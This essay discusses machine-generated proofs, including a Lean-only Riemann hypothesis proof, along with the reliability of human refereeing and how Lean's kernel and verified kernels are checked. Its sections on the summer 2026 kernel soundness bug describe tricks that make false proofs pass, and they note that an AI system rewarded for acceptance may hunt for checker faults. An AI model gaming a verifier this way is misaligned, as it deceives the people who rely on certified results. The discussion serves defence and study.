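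A proof that nobody understands still has some value, because an established truth has uses even if nobody can explain it. Many theorems in number theory begin with the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if it is true, the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate for the number of primes below x, is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For the roughly 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, the error would be less than 4 × 10²⁰. De Millo and Lipton answer that nobody goes through the literature removing the word "if", and that such theorems are valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. But even a proof that nobody understood would let people who want to know about primes use Schoenfeld's bound without the condition.

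### Methods and the purpose of mathematics

Yehuda Rav had made a more careful case for the usefulness of proofs in his 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* He imagined an oracle, PYTHIAGORA, that could settle every question at once, and argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson quote his reason: "the essence of mathematics resides in inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts". *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* sums up his view that theorems are the visible part of something larger. A proof contains constructions, distinctions and links to other problems that a reader cannot recover from the statement of the theorem.

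The imaginary oracle PYTHIAGORA would answer in one word whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Around 1920, the Norwegian mathematician Viggo Brun developed a new kind of sieve to make progress on this and similar problems. A sieve is a method for estimating how many numbers are left after striking out the multiples of various primes, and number theorists now use sieves for many other questions. If mathematicians could have looked up the answer to Goldbach's conjecture in 1900, they might have had less reason to invent these methods.

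A formal derivation offers more than PYTHIAGORA does, because it contains a complete argument. Those 17 million lines include methods sufficient to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and people may yet extract them. Rav would have expected this to be hard, because he thought formalization cuts the symbols off from the groups, spaces and other objects that the informal argument is about. A reader would have to work out again what the symbols mean. His case is therefore strongest against people who stop once they know whether the theorem is true. De Millo and Lipton cite the mathematician Terence Tao's related worry that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a problem by discouraging people from trying other approaches.

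William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, thought that understanding was the purpose of mathematics as a whole. In a 1994 essay he wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) uses this passage as an epigraph. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people wanting to understand a result they already knew was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He compared these people to newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list of answers.

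In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own research in algebra. What he considers his second-best theorem was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. A proof checker could have certified the theorem, but the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts to express it. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but its definitions appeared in a 700-page book and helped him solve a classical problem in his field.

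Thurston's claim is about what mathematicians should aim for. He did not say that Appel and Haken had failed to prove their theorem. Someone who agrees with him can also think that a machine check is enough for us to know a theorem is true. Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of the Standard View, also holds that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding.

### Correct proofs without value and valuable arguments with mistakes

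Weatherall and Wolfson generalize these ideas. They call a proof correct if someone could formalize it, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

Weatherall and Wolfson think correctness is not enough, for two reasons. First, a program could produce endless correct proofs of statements that are trivial or unrelated to anything mathematicians care about. Second, even when a statement is interesting, they think a proof should show why it is true by connecting it to results that people already understand. The Riemann hypothesis is highly interesting, so only the second reason would count against a machine proof of it. They concede that just knowing a theorem is true can be valuable if it helps to prove others.

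For the claim that correctness is not necessary, their main evidence is a series of productive mistakes:

- In 1895 Henri Poincaré published the paper that founded algebraic topology, which was full of errors. One was the claim that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same kinds of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, and this led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century.
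- In 1938 Lev Pontrjagin made a famous mistake in calculating homotopy groups of spheres. It led to a construction that now bears his name and René Thom's.
- Solomon Lefschetz's faulty work on the shapes of algebraic varieties, which are sets of solutions to polynomial equations, led W. V. D. Hodge to start what is now Hodge theory.
- Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his system. The failure gave a strong push to research on the foundations of mathematics, including Zermelo's.

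These examples show that failed proofs can be more valuable to mathematicians than many successful ones. A failed proof still cannot establish its conclusion, and Weatherall and Wolfson agree that people ultimately need a correct argument to be justified in believing a theorem. They answer that justification comes from the whole process of finding, testing and revising arguments, to which mistakes contribute. But Poincaré's error was valuable because he and others discovered it. If a checker had rejected his claim in 1895, he might have found the counterexample sooner. Weatherall and Wolfson's argument that correctness is not sufficient is therefore stronger than their argument that it is not necessary, and it is also the one that applies to a machine proof that has passed every check.

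Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss AI systems that write clear, readable proofs. They say that even such a text is "essentially sterile" and contributes to mathematics only if it stimulates new thinking in its readers. The same seems true of a human-written paper that nobody reads, so their point is no reason to value a good explanation less because a machine wrote it.

### Whether the Riemann hypothesis code is a proof

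In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defined a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. The code for the Riemann hypothesis does not meet this definition. They require a proof to be intelligible not only for the sake of insight, but also because intelligibility has let people believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since they can in principle check the argument themselves.

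De Toffoli and Duede's argument gives no reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis is false or that the code contains an error. They even begin by saying, as most people would, that AI "is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures". Duede and Kevin Davey had also argued earlier, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, that people can know a theorem by running a proof checker on a neural network's output. So De Toffoli and Duede are disputing whether the code counts as a "proof" and what kind of reason it gives people for believing the theorem. Tanswell and Berg make a similar complaint about the kind of reason it gives.

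Other critics separate checking from understanding less carefully. In November 2026 the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked online that her AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, but that she could neither check nor understand the solution, and nobody else could check it because it was 250,000 pages long. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) replied that people can check it by running a program. On this account, systems like Lean are meant to let people establish that a statement is valid without having to understand why. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and still say the result should have another name.

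Much of the disagreement over the Riemann hypothesis code seems to be about terminology. If everyone agreed to call the code a certificate and to keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow, the theorem would be just as true, the checkers' result would be just as good a reason to believe it, and nobody would understand it any better. Weatherall and Wolfson mention that De Toffoli herself argued in 2022, with John Burgess, that many disputes about the Standard View are merely terminological.

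Whether people call a derivation a proof can still affect what they do next. Thurston complained in 1994 that mathematicians give too much credit for proving theorems and too little for helping others understand them. If mathematicians treat the Riemann hypothesis as finished because a program has accepted a derivation of it, someone who spends ten years finding out why it is true may get little credit.

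## How reliably people check long proofs

The case for relying on a proof checker depends partly on how reliably people can check proofs by reading them. A careful reader will usually notice a false step in a short proof, but a long proof gives her more chances to miss one. Philosophers worried about this long before computers existed.

### Descartes and Hume on long demonstrations

In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work from the 1620s, René Descartes considered someone who has worked out how A is related to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but does not yet see how A is related to E because she has to remember the earlier steps. He advised her to run through the chain several times, faster and faster, until she hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole at once. This is good advice for a chain of five terms, but it is harder to follow for a proof of several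 hundred pages. A reader who misread a step the first time may also get used to the mistake when rereading, instead of noticing it.

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of mathematics are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. Nobody claims to be certain of the result of a very long addition. A long addition is only a series of short ones, so Hume concluded that there must be a little doubt about each short one too, and that these doubts add up.

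In a passage quoted in *Accepted Proofs* (Granville, 2023), Hume also wrote that a mathematician trusts his proof more each time he runs over it, more still when his friends approve, and most of all after "the universal assent and applauses of the learned world". So Hume thought that length reduces confidence and repeated checking restores it. How much it restores depends on how often readers miss errors and whether they miss the same ones.

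### Missed errors and reading time

Let p be the chance that a given step is wrong and the reader fails to notice. If the steps are independent, the chance that a proof of n steps contains no missed error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the proof probably contains at least one error that the reader missed. The table gives the same probability for other values.

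| Chance of a missed error at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If each of the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof counted as one step, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a missed error per step would mean about 1,700 missed errors. For a reader to have a 99 per cent chance of missing none, the chance per step would have to fall to about 1 in 1.7 billion.

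She would also need about 47,000 hours to read all 17 million lines at ten seconds a line, which is about 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred people could split the reading equally and finish in about three months, but each would have read only a hundredth of the proof.

Ten seconds a line is also fast for careful checking. Granville, a number theorist, needed weeks to referee a 104-page paper in his own field, even though he trusted the authors enough not to check every detail. And one line of code can stand for many logical steps. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, estimate that a person reading a thousand elementary inferences an hour would need centuries to read the largest formal proofs.

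### Why the error calculation is too pessimistic

The calculation would put most long theorems in serious doubt, partly because it wrongly assumes that readers miss errors independently. Readers tend to miss errors in clusters, for example because they have misunderstood a definition. Suppose that nine readers in ten miss nothing and the tenth misses an error at one step in 1,000. The average is still one missed error per 10,000 steps, but a reader picked at random now has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without missing an error, instead of 37 per cent.

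More readers also help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is wrong and each reader overlooks a tenth of the wrong steps. One reader then has a 37 per cent chance of catching every error, as calculated above. With a second, independent reader, the chance that they catch every error between them rises to 90 per cent. But if the second reader learned the subject from the same textbooks and finds the same false steps plausible, she may add very little.

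*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) treats a proof as a network in which several lines of argument may support the same claim. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a single chain of 200 steps fails about 18 per cent of the time. If two separate arguments of 100 steps each lead to the same conclusion, both fail less than 1 per cent of the time. A claim also becomes more credible if it leads to results that people have other reasons to believe.

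Viteri and DeDeo applied a model of this kind to 48 proofs in Coq and four human works, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even with an error rate of 1 in 100 at each step, the model gave the final theorem of each an average degree of belief above 0.9. This explains how people can become confident in long proofs, but it does not show that their confidence is justified. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that the same model can describe false beliefs.

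### Avigad on robust proofs

Avigad thinks the problem is particularly serious for the Standard View, which he defends. A single wrong step invalidates a formal derivation. If people can't reliably check a complete derivation by hand, it is hard to see how a much sketchier journal article could assure them that one exists. Yet mathematicians clearly judge many proofs correctly. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) tries to explain how by comparing proofs to bridges and other things engineers design to survive small faults.

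One strategy is to reduce what the reader has to check. For example, someone who knows the proof that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way can check the similar proof for the Gaussian integers (complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers) by looking only at the places where the two kinds of number differ. Dividing a proof into lemmas also helps, because a reader can use a lemma without keeping its proof in mind, and an author can often repair one lemma without changing the rest.

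Another way to help readers check proofs is to make mistakes easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a negative answer that a computer had given for a sum with no negative terms. Borwein thought it was good that the error was so obvious, because nobody would have believed the answer. Stating a lemma as generally as possible has a similar benefit, because a more general claim is easier to refute if it is false.

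Avigad also recommends having several routes to a result. If three independent routes each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

Avigad explains how long proofs can be reliable, but he gives no measured error rates, so his account does not establish how reliable they are. It also does not settle the argument about the Standard View. Larvor (2022) replies in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* that the view's critics can accept Avigad's observations about mathematical practice.

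These safeguards may be weaker when an AI system writes the proof. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), human proofs tend to have a "smell" that experienced mathematicians use to judge how convincing they are before checking the steps. Authors with poor intuition usually make superficial mistakes as well as deep ones, and the superficial ones alert the reader. But an AI system can present a false lemma in fluent, well-organized prose.

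*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that produces 100 papers, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician could spend all her time confirming the correct papers and still miss the wrong one. The essay concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable for mathematics. That is too strict, because mathematicians still use journals even though journals also publish errors. But mathematicians have some idea of which authors and arguments to trust in journals, and they have had little time to develop a similar sense for AI systems.

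### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which shops usually stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years, became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after he and Ferguson submitted it.

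Much of the difficulty came from the computer programs. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, put Hales's code at more than 50,000 lines and Ferguson's at 137,000. The 1995 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000. The main part of the review took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The reviewers tested particular assertions in detail and found all the ones they tested essentially correct. The journal's editors nevertheless wrote that the nature of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably", and published it without full certification from the referees.

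Spot checks like these are better at detecting widespread errors than rare ones. The later version of the proof uses about a thousand inequalities. If ten of them were false and the reviewers tested a hundred at random, they would miss all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one false inequality could invalidate the proof.

While preparing a more detailed text, Hales and his collaborators noticed a gap that the reviewers had missed. The published proof assumed, without a complete argument, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. They had to supply a substantial new argument to fill the gap. Most of the other errors they listed were minor.

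Hales had started a project to formalize the proof because he was frustrated with the refereeing. The work finished in 2014, after an estimated twenty work-years, and produced about half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The team had rewritten the proof and may have introduced some of these errors, so the total does not show how many the referees missed. Because it formalized a rewritten proof, the team does not say that it verified the original.

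The formal version also depended on people, who translated one statement by hand between two proof assistants. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Formalization still confirmed the theorem, and the referees had been right to believe the overall approach while saying they could not vouch for every step.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians use finite groups to describe symmetry. These groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, and Yu and Jia put its human-written proof at about ten thousand journal pages.

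Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But it still had a gap, because the part about quasithin groups, one of the main families of cases, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of roughly 1,200 pages, which did not change the list of groups.

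The trouble here was not a subtle mistake that a careful reader had overlooked. Each specialist could check his own part and assume that somebody else had dealt with the others. This kind of failure becomes more likely as proofs get longer, and the calculation with p and n does not cover it at all. A proof checker would have caught it, because it treats a missing lemma as an unproved assumption. (The company Axiom announced a machine formalization of the theorem in 2026.)

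Aschbacher has remained cautious about the human proof. According to Granville, Aschbacher has sometimes believed that the classification was complete and sometimes that it was not, though he trusted the overall plan.

### Errors that stood for years

Voevodsky became worried about human checking because of mistakes in his own work. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he recalled a paper from the early 1990s that much of his later research built on. Several groups studied it in seminars and used its results. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false only when he lectured on the material in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications.

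Another mistake lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to a result that Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov, but he could not find the error in their proof. Voevodsky remained convinced until 2013 that the proof was right. He blamed this partly on his and Kapranov's reputations. These experiences led him to work on proof assistants.

Granville observes that mathematicians usually find errors in published work when a result leads to something false or suspicious, and less often by rechecking the details. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on small gaps between primes. Their preprint only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas, but the lemmas resembled known results and experts believed them. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then used the method to deduce that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16. This seemed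 too good to be true, so they rechecked the argument and found a counterexample to one of the lemmas. Goldston, Yıldırım and János Pintz later found a correct version of the result.

Using a theorem in later work is a good way to test its proof because nobody has to read the whole proof. But this test works badly for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have long expected the hypothesis to be true and have already worked out many of its consequences. If the hypothesis were true but the 17-million-line proof wrong, those consequences would also be true, so they wouldn't expose the error.

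Readers may not hear about an error quickly, even when the paper appeared in a leading journal. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published topology papers in several of the best journals, including the *Annals of Mathematics*. Nikolai Mnev found a mistake that invalidated a main result and quietly told Biss and other experts. After four years without a correction, Mnev published his objection so that others would not build on the work.

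### Experiments on checking proofs

Case histories are a biased sample because people write more about famous failures than about the many papers that referees check without incident. Researchers have also studied how mathematicians judge proofs under more controlled conditions.

In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians as they decided whether arguments were valid and then interviewed them. Besides checking deductions, they built their own proofs of some steps, reasoned informally and tried examples. These methods are faster than writing out every inference. Trying an example can expose a false claim, but a general statement may still be false even if every example tried works.

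Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. That makes sense, because people who reject a proof can usually point to a particular flaw, which is stronger evidence than not having found one.

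Weber and Czocher's *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019) reports a third experiment, in which 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62 per cent accepted a computer-assisted argument as a proof and 39 per cent accepted a visual one, but more than 98 per cent agreed about each of the other three. The participants regarded the two controversial arguments as unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree about them. So the calculus result doesn't mean that mathematicians generally can't agree on what is valid. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a proof rather than whether a step is false.

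Training makes a large difference. Weber describes an earlier study in which only six of thirteen undergraduate mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, and only two of those six had a good mathematical reason.

All these experiments used short arguments, so they cannot show how accuracy changes over hundreds of pages. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), based on interviews with nine researchers, found that they sometimes go through a proof line by line and sometimes rely on others having already read it. Referees are supposed to check proofs themselves, but Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 journal editors and studied more than a hundred referee reports, describes this as surprisingly difficult.

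### Human checks of AI proofs in 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had proved. It released human-readable proofs as well as Lean versions. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no confirmed, substantial error in any of the main results.

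The amount of checking varied widely. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. Some reviewers worked through constants and lemmas, while others mainly considered the argument's structure. The eighth chapter, on a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies, raised the most doubt. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki describe that chapter as incompletely verified and say the record does not show that people have reproduced all ten proofs.

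The only apparent error that attracted much attention was the reviewers' mistake. In an early audit of the sixth chapter, about quantum games, they objected that a formula used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The original marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from a PDF. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it when they looked at the typeset page. People who check proofs can therefore reject correct steps as well as accept false ones.

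Later research provided some of the redundancy that Avigad recommends. One of the ten proofs had refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, and another mathematician then found a counterexample independently, though he had help from an AI model. A different researcher obtained a stronger version of OpenAI's result on the difficulty of finding the grid point closest to a given point. If that theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's result.

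The audit is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence of how well people check AI proofs, because Sienicki and Sienicki organized the project and wrote some of the reviews, including the mistaken one. The reviewers also knew that Lean had accepted formal versions of the results, which may have made them less likely to suspect an error.

OpenAI's much larger October release is a better test of proofs without that protection. By Xena's figures, the three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error were among roughly 400 without Lean code. That is a little under 1 per cent, close to the rate in the imaginary example of 100 papers. But it counts only errors found within weeks of the release, so the true rate could be considerably higher. Nobody will know until people have read the other papers or a proof checker has accepted formal versions of them.

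## How a proof checker works and how the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked

Several programs take part when Lean accepts a proof, but people need to trust only some of them. This distinction became important in the summer of 2026, when researchers found that Lean's kernel could accept false theorems, and again in November, when a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code.

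### From source code to an accepted theorem

A person or an AI system writes a Lean proof as source code. Lean's elaborator, a large program, expands this code into a full formal derivation by running the tactics and filling in what the code leaves unstated. It writes the derivation in a small core language, and the kernel reads only this derivation.

Every expression in the core language has a type. The type of the number 5 is ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement, so programmers also call a kernel a type checker.

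For example, the one-line proof that P → Q and Q → R together give P → R was `fun p => h2 (h1 p)`. It does not specify what p is. The elaborator adds this, and the kernel receives:

`fun (P Q R : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) (p : P) => h2 (h1 p)`

The kernel checks the function from the inside out. The label `p : P` makes p a proof of P, so `h1 p` has type Q and `h2 (h1 p)` has type R. The whole function therefore has the type the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it.

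If the author had written `h1 (h2 p)`, the kernel would have rejected it at `h2 p`, because `h2` takes a proof of Q but `p` is a proof of P.

Some steps are calculations. For the theorem 2 + 2 = 4, the elaborator records that the numerals stand for natural numbers and that the plus sign refers to a particular definition of addition. The kernel then evaluates both sides and gets 4 for each.

Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can cite it. The command `#print axioms` traces a theorem back through everything it cites and lists the axioms it depends on. Lean has three standard ones:

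- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, one can pick a member. This is a form of the axiom of choice.
- `Quot.sound`: if one forms a new type by treating related things as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction, then related things become equal.

An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap. Lean compiles the file with a warning, and `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms.

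Another program, lean4export, can write the accepted definitions, statements and derivations into a data file. Other checkers can read this file without running any of the author's code.

### What people have to trust

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design", because the kernel should reject any bad derivation the elaborator builds. But this protection works only if nothing interferes with the kernel. Lean source code can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean compiles the file. They are useful for writing tactics, but a malicious one could alter the computer's memory or write false results directly into the compiled files. The kernel therefore needs to check the proof again in a separate process that the author's code cannot reach.

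| What can go wrong | How people guard against it |
|---|---|
| The author adds an axiom or leaves a gap | List the axioms |
| The source contains malicious code | Compile it in isolation and check an export |
| The kernel has a programming fault | Use other kernels, including formally verified ones |
| The compiler, the runtime or the hardware is faulty | Use kernels in other programming languages, on other machines |
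| The logic itself is inconsistent | Prove it consistent, using assumptions from outside it |

(The runtime is the supporting code that a program uses while it runs.)

*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, shows why no single check is enough. Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as a prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks. Running the kernel again exposes a third, which had bypassed it the first time. The other three use misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, so only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them.

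Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof. They exploited a bug in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings of text, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using an AI model to review code.

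### The soundness bug of summer 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

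De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the problem to how the kernel handled some definitions. In Lean, people define many types by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. One can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, so its definition uses a list of trees. De Moura calls such a definition nested. To handle it, the kernel builds an auxiliary type that replaces the list of trees.

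Some types also have a phantom parameter, which the description of their contents never mentions. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it built the auxiliary type, and it did not check what the author had put in them. An author could hide an expression there that broke the rules and then derive `False`, a statement that has no valid proof. Every statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

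On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in Lean's logic.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used an older version with an unrelated fault that made it accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed that fault a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that his AI model had seen the report of the fault.

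De Moura names no accepted theorem that depended on the bug, but he does not report a recheck of all existing proofs. A proof was unlikely to depend on the bug by accident, because the elaborator catches the bad expression. To exploit it, an author had to use a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. A formally verified kernel has since checked all of Mathlib, which gives direct evidence about that library.

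On 22 July Lean (2026) had released a fix for another fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault could be exploited only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, so checking an export avoided it. Kumar's bug was more serious because it could survive an export, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). After Kumar's discovery, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

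### Independent kernels

Multiplying two kernels' error rates underestimates the chance that both will accept a false machine-generated proof. If each kernel had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million. But Kumar's file, unlike a random false proof, combined two unrelated faults, and an AI system that gets a reward whenever a checker accepts its work may search for such combinations.

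The kernels may also share mistakes. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official one because he had based its handling of these definitions on the official code. A second kernel adds more protection if its author works from the rules of the logic instead of translating an existing program.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a proof assistant does not have to store complete derivations. Robin Milner had shown half a century earlier that a programming language can allow only a few trusted functions to create theorems. Every theorem must then have come from those functions, so the software can discard the steps. Lean keeps the steps so that other programs can check them, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares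 this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught Selsam's examples. This partly answers the objection, though Selsam was looking for faults and not relying on a theorem that turned out to be false. Paulson also objects that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, and that criticism fits Kumar's bug well. Isabelle builds its nested types from simpler ones outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction would not make the kernel accept `False`. But stored derivations let strangers test a proof with programs its author had no part in choosing, which is especially valuable when nobody has read the proof.

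The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs many checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A checker may also decline a proof that uses a feature it does not support, and the site counts these cases separately.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

Testing a kernel can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that became part of Lean's distribution in October 2026 and has a formal proof of its consistency. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a model in set theory. This means that sets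 can play the roles of Lean's types and their members so that everything con-leche has accepted is true of them. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

This applies to con-leche as a method of checking, but a fault in the compiler or the runtime could still make the running program behave differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean's compiler and the Rust compiler are unlikely to contain the same fault, so people can guard against compiler faults by running both kernels.

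Verification has not made the checking slower. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel on the same development. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

### Why the regress has no absolute end

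The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that kernel has a fault, the proof could be wrong. Checking it with other kernels makes a mistake less likely but not impossible.

There is also a limit that better programming can't remove. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a companion to his result about undecidable sentences, says roughly that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Applied to Lean, the argument runs:

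1. Suppose a kernel accepts exactly the derivations that Lean's rules allow.
2. Suppose Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that this kernel never accepts a derivation of `False`.
3. Lean would then have proved that its own rules allow no derivation of `False`, which means that they are consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can prove this only if its rules are in fact inconsistent.

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to trust Lean. Con-leche's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the set theory in which it builds its models is consistent. Someone could prove this assumption in a still stronger theory, but would then have to trust that theory.

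Earlier work on simpler proof assistants shows when the extra assumption is needed. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) studied what a logic can establish about a copy of itself. Without an axiom of infinity, which guarantees infinitely many objects, they can prove their logic consistent by constructing a model with one individual and two truth values. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the logic is then too weak for arithmetic. With an axiom of infinity, the proof needs a larger universe of sets than the original logic provides. John Harrison had found the same difference when he verified the kernel of HOL Light.

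For Lean, researchers know fairly precisely how strong the assumption has to be. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard theory of sets, remains consistent when one adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin, proves the stronger result that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in second-order arithmetic, for instance through Schoenfeld's bound on the number of primes, which holds if and only if the hypothesis is true.

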